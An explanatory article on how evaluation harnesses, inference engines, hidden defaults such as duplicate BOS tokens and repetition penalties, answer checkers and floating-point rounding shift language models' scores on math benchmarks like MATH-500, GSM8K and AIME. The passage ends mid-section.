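# How software versions, inference engines and answer checkers change language models' scores on math benchmarks

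## From a model's response to a benchmark score

A math benchmark is a fixed set of mathematics problems, each with a known correct answer, called the reference answer. Researchers and AI companies compare language models by giving them the same problems and scoring each model by the percentage it solves. The score depends on software as well as the model, though people tend to quote it as a property of the model alone. A language model is only a very large file of numbers, called weights, and it takes several programs to get an answer out of that file and decide whether the answer is right. Changing any of these programs can change the score even when the weights stay the same.

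An evaluation harness, such as lm-evaluation-harness or lighteval, sends the questions to the model, collects the responses and computes the score. The harness uses an inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama or Hugging Face transformers, to load the model's weights and generate the responses. The engine in turn uses numerical libraries and a driver for the GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic. An answer checker then extracts the final answer from each response and checks whether it matches the reference answer. All of this software, with its version numbers, is called the software stack.

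### One problem from start to finish

In a right triangle DEF, with the right angle at E, the side EF has length 7 and sin D = 0.7. What is DE? The problem belongs to MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems, and EvalScope's *MATH-500*, a documentation page for another harness, prints the whole item. Since sin D is EF/DF, the side DF must be 10, and Pythagoras gives DE = √(100 − 49) = √51. The reference answer in the dataset is the string `\sqrt{51}`, written in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics. (The model gets no picture, only the code that draws one. That code puts D at (√51, 7) and E at (0, 7), so a model could read the answer off the coordinates and skip the trigonometry.)

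The harness first puts the question into a prompt template. EvalScope's template adds a request to reason step by step and to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame. Other evaluators word the request differently. The research institute Epoch AI asks for a last line that begins with "ANSWER:". According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, a response without that line gets no points, even if the mathematics is correct. Most current models are also meant to receive the user's message between special markers, which are added by a second template, the chat template. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that leaving out the templates lowers accuracy, especially for models trained to follow instructions.

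A tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The inference engine works only on these numbers. It runs them through the model and obtains a score z for every token in the vocabulary, which it turns into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. At T = 0 the formula is undefined, so engines use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature the engine uses sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. The top_p setting limits the draw to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, such as 0.95. The seed is the number that fixes the random draws, so a different seed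 usually gives a different solution and sometimes a different answer. Greedy decoding uses no random draws, but it still does not guarantee identical text, because rounding errors can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and all the text after that token may then differ.

The engine appends the chosen token and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker or the response hits a length limit. A response that hits the limit often has no final answer, so the harness counts it as wrong.

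Suppose the response ends with "DE = `\boxed{\sqrt{51}}`". The checker extracts the contents of the box, finds that they match the reference answer, and awards a point. If the model has not followed the format, the checker needs another way to find the answer. Liquid AI's *MATH-500* describes the chain of fallbacks that this model developer uses to evaluate its own models. The checker uses the last box, or if there is none, looks for a phrase such as "the answer is". If that fails too, it takes the last number in the response. From "so DE is the square root of 51", the last-number rule on its own would extract 51, and the checker would mark a correct answer wrong, which is called a false negative. Liquid AI's checker also tries the whole response, and then each of its last 150 lines, before marking the answer wrong. A false positive is a point awarded for a wrong answer.

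Comparing the two answers can also go wrong. `51^{1/2}` equals `\sqrt{51}` but is a different string. To accept it, a checker has to test symbolic equivalence (whether two expressions have the same mathematical value), usually with the algebra library SymPy. One checker may accept the rounded decimal 7.14 and another reject it, so the same response can be scored differently depending on which checker the evaluator has installed.

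What remains is arithmetic. The documentation in lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* gives the order as filter, score, reduce, aggregate: extract the answer, compare it, collapse repeated attempts at the same question into one result, and average over the questions. The usual measure is Pass@1, the share of questions that the model answers correctly on a single attempt. Evaluators who sample often make several attempts and average them:

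Pass@1 = correct responses / (questions × attempts per question)

Liquid AI makes five attempts at each of the 500 problems, at temperature 0.6 and with no fixed seed, so its score is calculated over 2,500 attempts. The "reduce" step is worth checking in any harness configuration because, according to the same documentation, it can also take a majority vote over the attempts. A majority vote is a legitimate measurement, but it usually gives a higher score than Pass@1, so the two should be listed in separate columns.

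### The benchmarks

Five test sets recur in the research on evaluation software.

MATH is the oldest of the competition sets. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and reserved 5,000 for testing. The best language model they tried solved 6.9%. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 out of 20, missing two because of arithmetic errors. The answers include fractions, radicals, intervals, matrices and polynomials as well as plain numbers, so an answer checker has many chances to make mistakes on MATH and its subsets.

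MATH-500 consists of the 500 MATH test problems left over from an earlier experiment. To get more training data, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) moved the other 4,500 test problems into its training set and used the remaining 500 for evaluation. OpenAI's notes to the published data say the 500 were drawn uniformly at random, although EvalScope calls them "carefully selected". They include 43 problems of the easiest level and 134 of the hardest.

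MATH-Hard, or MATH Level 5, consists of the 1,324 hardest MATH test problems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used it in its public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), each prompt showed the model five solved examples, and the model had to end its response with a prescribed sentence.

GSM8K is much easier. It has 8,500 grade-school word problems with numerical answers, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to write the problems (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021), and 1,319 of them form the test set.

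The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with two 15-question papers a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to compare, and the checker's main difficulty is extracting the final answer from the model's response.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Value of one question, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
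| MATH (full test set) | 5,000 | 0.02 |
| MATH-Hard | 1,324 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 3.3 |

One more correct answer on AIME raises a model's score as much as about 17 more correct answers on MATH-500. Chance alone can change a score by more than that. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models with 20 seeds each, and a single model's Pass@1 on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points.

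Repeated attempts average out this kind of luck, but they don't correct for a checker that makes the same mistake every time. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, a project that tests models on newly held competitions, average four responses per question, so one unlucky response on a 30-question contest lowers the score by 0.8 points. But if the parser, the part of the checker that reads the answer, cannot read the right answer to one question, the checker can reject all four responses and lower the score by 3.3 points. They warn that on contests this small "even minor parser errors can have a disproportionate impact".

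### Changed text and changed verdicts

Software can change a score by changing the text the model produces or how that text is graded. The prompt template, tokenizer, inference engine and its settings, numerical libraries, driver and GPU can all alter the text. The extraction rules, algebra library and comparison with the reference answer are applied after the response is finished, so they can alter only the grade.

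Hugging Face lists an example from MATH-Hard in which a model's response ends "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars". The leaderboard's old checker found no answer in it, while the replacement, a program called Math-Verify, extracts 5 from the same text.

The distinction matters in practice because an evaluator who has saved a model's responses can test a new checker without a GPU. If the old and new checkers score the same file, any difference between the two scores comes from the checker. In lm-evaluation-harness, the log_samples option saves all the model's outputs for later analysis and is on by default, according to the tool's documentation. The chip company Cerebras documents a companion option, predict_only, that saves the outputs without scoring them. Epoch AI routinely applies three checkers to the same answers, which gives three scores: a string comparison with a few tidying rules,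 a SymPy test that also recognises 5/2 and 2.5 as equal, and a language model that judges whether the answers match. Outsiders can also compare checkers when the evaluator has published the raw responses, as Balunovic and colleagues have.

A change to the text takes more work to study because someone has to generate all the responses again. With sampling, the new responses would differ from the old ones even if the software hadn't changed, so comparing one run before the change with one run after it proves very little. Different text also affects the score only when it changes a final answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. There are many ways to write out the solution to the triangle problem, for example, and most of them end in √51.

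In real upgrades the two effects often occur together, since a new harness version may change both the template and the extraction rule. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two harnesses, lighteval and evalchemy, on AIME 2024, keeping the model, hardware, decoding settings and three seeds fixed. One model scored 26.6% under both. The other, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2% under lighteval and 17.7% under evalchemy. They call such differences "generally small", at 1 to 2 points, but this one is 4.5 points. Three runs of 30 questions make only 90 responses, though, so the gap amounts to four responses. The two scores alone don't show whether the model solved four fewer problems or one checker missed four correct answers. Running one checker over both sets of saved responses would mostly settle that.

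### Scores close to 100%

Four responses in ninety matter more now than when models scored 7% on MATH, because the best models now score close to 100%. *MATH 500*, by the independent benchmarking company Vals AI, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on MATH-500 in January 2026, with 96.4%. Vals AI's *AIME* ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on that benchmark in April 2026, with 98.13%. Vals AI has since stopped running either benchmark on new models because it considers both saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are bunched together near the top.

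When a model solves nearly every problem, a small fault in the checker can account for a large share of its measured errors. Suppose a model solves a share *a* of the problems, and the checker wrongly rejects a share *f* of its correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The measured score is then *a*(1 − *f*). With *f* at 1%, a model at 50% drops only to 49.5%, but a model at 99% drops to about 98%, which roughly doubles its apparent error rate. Mistakes in the benchmark also matter more at high scores. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, which is negligible for a model at 50% but not for one at 97%.

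The top three models on Vals AI's MATH-500 list score 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%. One question separates first place from second, and one separates second from third, so a single false negative could reorder them. The ranking uses the checker that OpenAI published with the MATH-500 data, which OpenAI warns "will sometimes reject correct answers".

A second evaluator, Artificial Analysis, reports higher scores than Vals AI. Its *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives GPT-5 99.4% at the high reasoning setting, compared with Vals AI's 96.0%, and gives OpenAI's o3 99.2%, compared with 94.6%. These gaps equal 17 and 23 of the 500 questions. GPT-5's error rate is nearly seven times as high at Vals AI (4%) as at Artificial Analysis (0.6%). Some of the difference may have nothing to do with checkers, since the reasoning settings may differ, and Vals AI describes its set as its own sample of 500 MATH problems, which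 may not be the usual ones. The two leaderboards don't show how many of the 17 questions separating GPT-5's scores it got wrong and how many a checker misjudged.

To reduce random variation in AIME scores, Vals AI runs each model eight times on 60 questions from two years of the exam, for a total of 480 responses. The leader is 1.25 points, or six responses, ahead of the two models tied for second. If the checker misread the leader's correct answers to one question in all eight runs, the leader would lose credit for eight responses, which is more than its lead.

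## Choosing and configuring the inference engine

Anyone who evaluates a model with public weights has to pick an inference engine. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 of them in January 2026 for *The Silent Hyperparameter*. Evaluators who avoid the plainest engine, Hugging Face transformers, usually do so because it is slow. In the paper's GSM8K tests, transformers produced 12 tokens a second with a 30-billion-parameter model, and SGLang produced 137 with the same model on the same GPU. The choice of engine can also change scores, and it lowered one model's by 16.6 percentage points, even though every engine in principle does the same calculation with the weights.

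### Five models on six engines

Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with transformers as the reference. They used five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and held the rest of the setup fixed: one Nvidia H100 GPU, FP16 (16-bit) precision, greedy decoding, a batch size of one and a single version of each engine. They applied each model's chat template themselves and passed the finished prompt to the engine, so no engine could substitute its own template. They ran each combination with 12 seeds. GSM8K was the only math benchmark; the others tested science, factual recall and programming.

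The GSM8K scores, in percent, were:

| Model | transformers | vLLM | SGLang | LMDeploy | Ollama | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83 | 90.47 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.75 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23 | 83.85 | 84.23 | 84.53 | 74.30 | 10.24 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.47 | 78.32 | 78.24 | 73.54 | 61.87 | 16.60 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.74 | 91.72 | 91.74 | 91.79 | 91.81 | 0.09 |
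| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.39 | 94.16 | 94.31 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 0.38 |

The table omits llama.cpp, whose scores were never more than 0.38 points from those of transformers. For the three Qwen3 models the engine hardly matters, since 0.38 points is five questions out of 1,319. The small DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, answered 219 fewer questions correctly on Ollama than on transformers.

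The DeepSeek model scored 61.87% on Ollama with all 12 seeds, so repeating the run there would not have exposed the problem.

Running all the models on the same engine doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Qwen3 4B leads the DeepSeek model by 12 points on transformers and by 29 on Ollama. The gap is wider on Ollama because something in that engine lowers the DeepSeek model's score but not Qwen3's.

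### An extra token at the start

Many models expect every text to start with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The chat template normally includes this token, and many tokenizers also add one by default, so a program that applies the template and then tokenizes the result can end up with two. Hugging Face's documentation for transformers warns that the duplicate can hurt a model's performance, and recommends setting add_special_tokens=False when tokenizing text that has already been through a template. A user of another DeepSeek distilled model had the same problem. According to irvingjr, in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, a popular training tool also leaves add_special_tokens on.

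In the engine comparison, Ollama added a BOS token to prompts that already had one, even in its "raw" mode, which is meant to leave the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same with the DeepSeek model. Neither engine gave a warning. When Pape and colleagues removed the extra token, the Llama model's score rose by 8.34 points on Ollama. The DeepSeek model's score rose by 7.35 points on Ollama and by 4.70 on LMDeploy, where it reached 78.24%, the same as on SGLang and llama.cpp. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no BOS token.

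Stripping BOS tokens from every prompt can also lower scores, because some models need one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, traced a fall in GSM8K accuracy with Google's Gemma 3 on vLLM to a BOS token that the engine had failed to apply.

### A penalty for repeating tokens

Ollama's other costly default was a repetition penalty of 1.1. A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, to keep a model from getting stuck in a loop. In its usual form, with penalty θ, the engine replaces a token's score z with

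z / θ if z is positive, and z × θ if z is negative.

A value of 1.0 therefore turns the penalty off. Higher values can cause errors in math because solutions have to repeat earlier numbers and text. Suppose a model has calculated that the sandwiches cost $15 and needs to copy that number into a sum. It gives "15" a score of 20 and "16", which hasn't appeared yet, a score of 19. Dividing 20 by a penalty of 1.1 gives 18.2, so the engine writes "16". Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because the engine applies the penalty before it picks the highest score.

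Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points and the Llama model's by 1.67, but didn't change Qwen3 4B's. The penalty may also have shortened some responses by breaking up loops, since greedy decoding can make the DeepSeek model repeat itself. On the science benchmark, the DeepSeek model's responses averaged over 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on transformers.

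These are all the corrections to hidden defaults that Pape and colleagues tried on GSM8K:

| Correction | Engine | Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra BOS token | Ollama | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 | 82.64 | 8.34 |
| Remove the extra BOS token | Ollama | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.87 | 69.22 | 7.35 |
| Remove the extra BOS token | LMDeploy | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 73.54 | 78.24 | 4.70 |
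| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 | 75.97 | 1.67 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.87 | 73.54 | 11.67 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | Qwen3 4B | 90.75 | 90.75 | 0.00 |

### Why the gains don't add up

For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the two gains add up to 19.02 points, more than the 16.60-point gap to transformers. If the gains were additive, Ollama would score 80.89%, higher than any engine in the comparison.

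Pape and colleagues measured each correction with the other fault still in place, so the sum of the two gains can be higher or lower than the gain from making both corrections together. Some questions are marked correct after either fix alone and count towards both gains. Others might need both fixes, in which case they count towards neither.

The paper reports no run with both corrections, but its other results allow a guess. With the penalty off and the extra token still there, Ollama scored 73.54%, the same as LMDeploy with its own extra token. Removing that token raised LMDeploy's score to 78.24%. If Ollama improved by the same amount, removing its token would add 4.70 points with the penalty off, compared with 7.35 points with the penalty on. Adding the separate gains from the two corrections would therefore count 2.65 points, or about 35 questions, twice.

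For the Llama model, the two gains sum to 10.01 points, close to its 9.93-point gap to transformers. An evaluator can't know in advance whether the sum will match the gap, so the only reliable test is a run with every correction switched on at once.

### Caching, CUDA graphs and ties

Inference engines do the arithmetic in different orders, so their rounding errors differ even when the prompts and settings are identical. Pape and colleagues switched off several of the features that cause these differences, one at a time.

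With prefix caching, an engine stores its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. It then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the rounding. All of the five engines except LMDeploy cache prefixes by default. Disabling prefix caching changed GSM8K scores by at most about a point, in either direction.

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine replays as a block, which avoids the delay of launching each one separately. Turning these graphs off changed GSM8K scores by at most 0.15 points.

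Inference engines also break ties between tokens differently. FP16 keeps so few digits that two tokens can have exactly equal scores. In that case PyTorch, the library underneath transformers, takes the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searches for the highest score with many parallel threads, so its choice depends on which thread finishes first. When Pape and colleagues patched LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule, the GSM8K scores of the three models they tested changed by less than half a point.

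On GSM8K, the numerical effects are small compared with those of the hidden defaults, but GSM8K has 1,319 easy questions with short solutions. The effects can be larger on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark with 198 hard questions. The tie-breaking patch alone lowered the DeepSeek model's score there by 3.54 points, or seven questions, and disabling Ollama's prefix cache raised it by the same amount. Qwen3 30B scored 45.45% on GPQA Diamond with transformers and 40.15% with vLLM, although its GSM8K scores on the two engines are almost identical.

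The tie-breaking rule even changed a ranking. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by one question on LMDeploy but lost to it on transformers. With the patch, Qwen3 4B came out ahead on LMDeploy too. The order changed in only this one of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mostly because the other models' scores were too far apart.

Pape and colleagues didn't test MATH, AIME or any model above 30 billion parameters. AIME has 30 hard questions with long solutions, so it will probably behave more like GPQA than like GSM8K, but that is a guess. They also checked whether the gaps on GSM8K depend on their setup. The gaps stayed about the same with sampling at temperature 0.7, and the largest gap was slightly larger, at 17.2 points, on a different GPU, the L40. With four requests per batch, on the engines that supported it, the DeepSeek model still scored about 4.5 points lower on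 LMDeploy than on transformers.

### Scores and individual answers

A model can get the same score on two engines while answering different questions correctly. Pape and colleagues therefore counted how often a model's final answer differed from its answer on transformers, whether or not either was correct. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model on Ollama again had the most differences, with 361 questions, or 27.37%.

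The net loss was 219 correct answers, so 142 of the changed answers had no net effect on the score. Some of these replaced one wrong answer with another. The rest were gains and losses that cancelled out, at most 71 of each. Similarly, when SGLang ran without CUDA graphs, the GSM8K scores of all three models tested stayed the same, but some individual answers changed.

Matching total scores are therefore weak evidence that two engines are set up alike. Comparing the answers question by question is a stricter test, and it requires no extra runs if the evaluator has saved the responses.

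### New versions of the same engine

An outdated inference engine can lower a model's math score by ignoring a setting. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, at several hosting companies. It ran the model 32 times on AIME 2025 at each company, with the effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports a median score of 93.3% at six of the companies and 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure, a difference of four questions out of 30. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been using an older version of the vLLM inference engine, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. After the update, Azure also scored 93.3%.

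A new version of an inference engine can also alter an evaluation by changing the default settings. In version 0.8.0, released in March 2025, vLLM began taking the temperature and other sampling settings from a configuration file that comes with the model, unless the user sets them. An evaluator who had not set the temperature could upgrade and get a different decoding method from the same script.

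The same release removed the fixed default seed, and vLLM 0.9.0 then set it to 0, so that separate runs give the same output even when sampling. This helps with debugging, but five separate runs without explicit seeds could now be copies of one run, and the spread of their scores would then understate the variation from sampling. The release notes list these changes but include no benchmark scores for them.

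The hidden tokens added to a prompt can also change between versions. llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* corrected a mismatch that could put two BOS tokens in a prompt. In April 2026, *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) changed the project's conversion program so that Gemma 4 files would be set to have a BOS token added, with special handling for files from before the fix. The date of the converted model file can therefore matter as well as the engine version.

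Outright bugs are harder to spot because the output still looks sensible. Gu and colleagues collected 90 reports of such silent errors in vLLM and SGLang and studied the 70 that developers had resolved. Lower accuracy on benchmarks was the most common symptom, at 43.8%. In one case, Gemma 3 had to add up a food order. It reached $29 on transformers, but on vLLM it got the price of each item right, then added the sandwiches three times and ended at $100. vLLM was limiting every layer of the model to the most recent part of the text, when it should have limited only some layers. The developers took months to find this bug. The collection can't show how often an upgrade causes such a bug, since it contains only problems that someone noticed and reported.

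The forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2* offers weaker evidence. Developers there describe lower rewards in reinforcement learning after upgrading vLLM, and they suspected the sampling code. A training reward isn't a benchmark score, but 0.10.2 is also the version in Pape and colleagues' comparison. By May 2026 vLLM had reached 0.22.0, which runs some Qwen3 models through a newly written component by default. The scores in the first table are a reason to check an engine, but they don't reliably predict how its current version will behave.

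### Aligning an engine before the evaluation

The checks below need little computing time. They have to cover each model separately, because a default setting that is harmless for one model can severely distort another's scores.

The evaluator first checks the input tokens by applying the chat template in transformers, saving the resulting list of token IDs, and comparing it with the list the engine actually fed to the model. Comparing the prompts as text can miss a BOS token that the engine may add afterwards. If the engine reports only the number of input tokens, a count one higher than the reference strongly suggests an extra BOS token. The lists should match exactly before the evaluator studies anything else.

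Next, the evaluator should print the sampling settings in effect after the engine has combined the user's request, the model's configuration file and its own defaults. The evaluator should then explicitly set the temperature, top_p, repetition penalty, seed, maximum length and, where it exists, reasoning effort. The repetition penalty should be 1.0 unless the model's developer recommends otherwise. The Azure case shows that even an explicit setting can have no effect. A quick test for reasoning effort is to run a few questions at medium and at high and see whether the responses get longer.

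The next step is to run a small set of questions through both the engine and transformers, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. In early 2024 a user of the Open LLM Leaderboard reported, in the thread *cannot reproduce gsm8k score with vllm*, a GSM8K score of 72.48 on vLLM against the leaderboard's 68.54. The user had also switched to a newer version of the harness, so the engine may not have caused the difference. A full run took more than 15 hours on the reference engine and about an hour and a half on vLLM. A maintainer suggested running 20 questions on the reference engine and comparing the responses and log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens).

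Twenty random questions are enough to catch a serious fault in an engine's answers. If an engine changes 27% of final answers, as Ollama did with the DeepSeek model, the chance that none of the 20 answers change is about 0.2%. Twenty questions are still far too few for comparing scores, because each is worth five percentage points.

Small numerical differences between engines are "somewhat expected" and usually don't affect quality, according to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*. The GSM8K results support this for vLLM, which scored within 0.4 points of transformers on all five models. As a rough guide to what counts as small, Pape and colleagues found that the top token's log-probability typically differed by less than 0.01 between most engines and transformers, up to the point where the two responses diverged.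 A difference of 0.1 changes the probability by about 10%, which can be enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

When the differences are larger than that, the evaluator can switch features off one by one and try an older version of the engine. Developers resolving silent errors do much the same: Gu and colleagues found that they toggled settings in over 60% of cases and compared engines in about half. For faults that survive this, they built a tool, EKKA, that compares the two engines component by component inside the model. It calculates

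R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / ‖X_R − Y_R‖

where X_T is a component's output in the engine under test, X_R is its output in the reference engine at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference output in the more precise FP32 format. The denominator is the error that rounding alone produces. A ratio near 1 therefore means that the engine is no further off than rounding would explain. In their tests 99% of correct components stayed at or below 1.41, and faulty ones ranged from 3 to over 1,000. On 17 known bugs, the tool had the faulty component among its three suspects in 80% of single attempts, at an average cost of about $30 per bug.

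The last step is to settle on the engine, its version and its settings before looking at any benchmark results. No engine in the comparison was best throughout. Transformers had the best average rank, but vLLM would overtake it if GSM8K were left out. An evaluator who tried every engine could report only the highest score. On GPQA, for example, Qwen3 4B scored three points higher on llama.cpp than on transformers. Pape and colleagues found no evidence that anyone does this on purpose, but it can happen unintentionally if people investigate the engine only when a score looks too low. A fault found late is therefore a reason to rerun every model in the comparison, including those whose scores looked fine.

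## Controlling rounding errors from batch size, GPU count and number format

Rounding errors can change a model's response to the same question even when the evaluator uses greedy decoding and fixes the engine and all its settings. A language model's calculation consists mostly of long sums, and because computers round intermediate results, each sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the batch size and the number of GPUs, and the size of the error depends on the number format.

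### The order of addition

Engines commonly run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps very few digits. The next number after 1 that it can hold is 1.0078125, so any result in between has to become one or the other. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078125

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

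In the first line, the two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up. In the second line, each small number is added to the 1 separately, and rounding removes it because it is less than half the gap. The exact answer is 1.0043, and FP32, a 32-bit format, gives that to several decimal places in either order. Order also affects FP32 results, but much less. For example, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders changes the last binary digits of the result.

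FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has three more bits of precision than BF16, so its rounding steps are 8 times finer, but it covers a narrower range of magnitudes. FP32's rounding steps are 8,192 times finer than FP16's.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A GPU divides its work among many cores. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the numerical library may split each sum into parts, compute them on different cores and add the subtotals. The batch size therefore affects the order of addition.

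The number of GPUs also affects rounding errors, because it can change the order in which numbers are added. Large models often run on several GPUs with tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights. In some layers, each GPU calculates part of a sum, and the GPUs then combine their parts. One GPU might add eight numbers from left to right, while two GPUs would add four each and then add the two subtotals.

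Rounding errors rarely change the next token, because the most probable token is usually much more probable than the second. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model over 32,640 token positions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 320 positions in BF16, at 45 in FP16 and at none in FP32. In a separate FP16 test, every change occurred where the top two tokens were nearly tied.

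A single rounding difference can alter the rest of a response. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced one at the 280th step of a response from Qwen3 8B. The logit of one token (its score before the engine turns it into a probability) fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead. BF16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so this was the smallest change the format allows. On a math problem, one version of the response may then contain an error that the other avoids, or run until it hits the length limit.

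Rounding errors especially affect models that reason at length, because their responses contain many near-ties between possible next tokens. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another. They compared the responses of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the model that did so badly on Ollama, across several hardware settings. On AIME 2024, its responses first diverged after an average of about 46 tokens in BF16 and about 430 in FP16.

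### Why temperature 0 and a fixed seed don't prevent it

Temperature 0 removes random sampling and a seed makes it repeatable, but neither controls the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows how much variation can remain. The AI company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

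The post attributes differences between repeated runs mainly to changes in batch size. A server processes together whatever requests it has at that moment, so a request's batch size depends on how busy the server is. An evaluator with a private server controls all the requests, but the batch still shrinks and grows as some responses finish before others. Another common explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. The post rejects this as the main cause because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same bits every time.

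In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's control test, no token changed when they ran each text alone a second time, which supports this explanation. But Qi and colleagues found that on Nvidia's H100, repeated runs of one prompt at batch size one gave different responses with the default attention software, cuDNN. Disabling cuDNN attention made the responses identical. An evaluator can therefore rely on a batch size of one only after checking that identical runs match.

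With sampling, the seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities that the engine compares them with. Suppose the engine picks token A for any draw below 0.5000 in one run, but rounding lowers that threshold to 0.4998 in another. A draw of 0.4999 then gives token A in the first run and a different token in the second.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that the same model and prompt, run on a server with a varying load, scored between 61.0% and 64.3% on a set of GSM8K questions. Between the two runs that differed most, 9.8% of the verdicts switched between correct and incorrect, so many of the gains and losses must have cancelled out.

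### The same models in 12 settings

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores more systematically in a paper that the NeurIPS conference lists under a new title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: two DeepSeek models that reason at length and two ordinary instruction-tuned models. They used vLLM with greedy decoding and varied the GPU type (Nvidia L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They ran these 12 settings in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

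The table gives the standard deviation of each model's 12 scores, in percentage points:

| Model | Benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | AIME 2024 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
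| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | MATH-500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | MATH-500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract reports variation of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length. Both figures are standard deviations, for the DeepSeek Qwen model on AIME in BF16, so the highest and lowest results differ by more than that. The accuracy figure is 9.15 points across 12 scores, which requires a gap of at least 17.5 points between the highest and lowest. On a 30-question exam, the gap must be at least six questions, or 20 points.

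FP32 almost eliminated the variation. FP16 reduced it for the two instruction-tuned models, but not reliably for the reasoning models. The DeepSeek Llama model's AIME scores varied more in FP16 than in BF16.

On MATH-500 the effect is much smaller. These are the DeepSeek Qwen model's scores on the A100, in percent:

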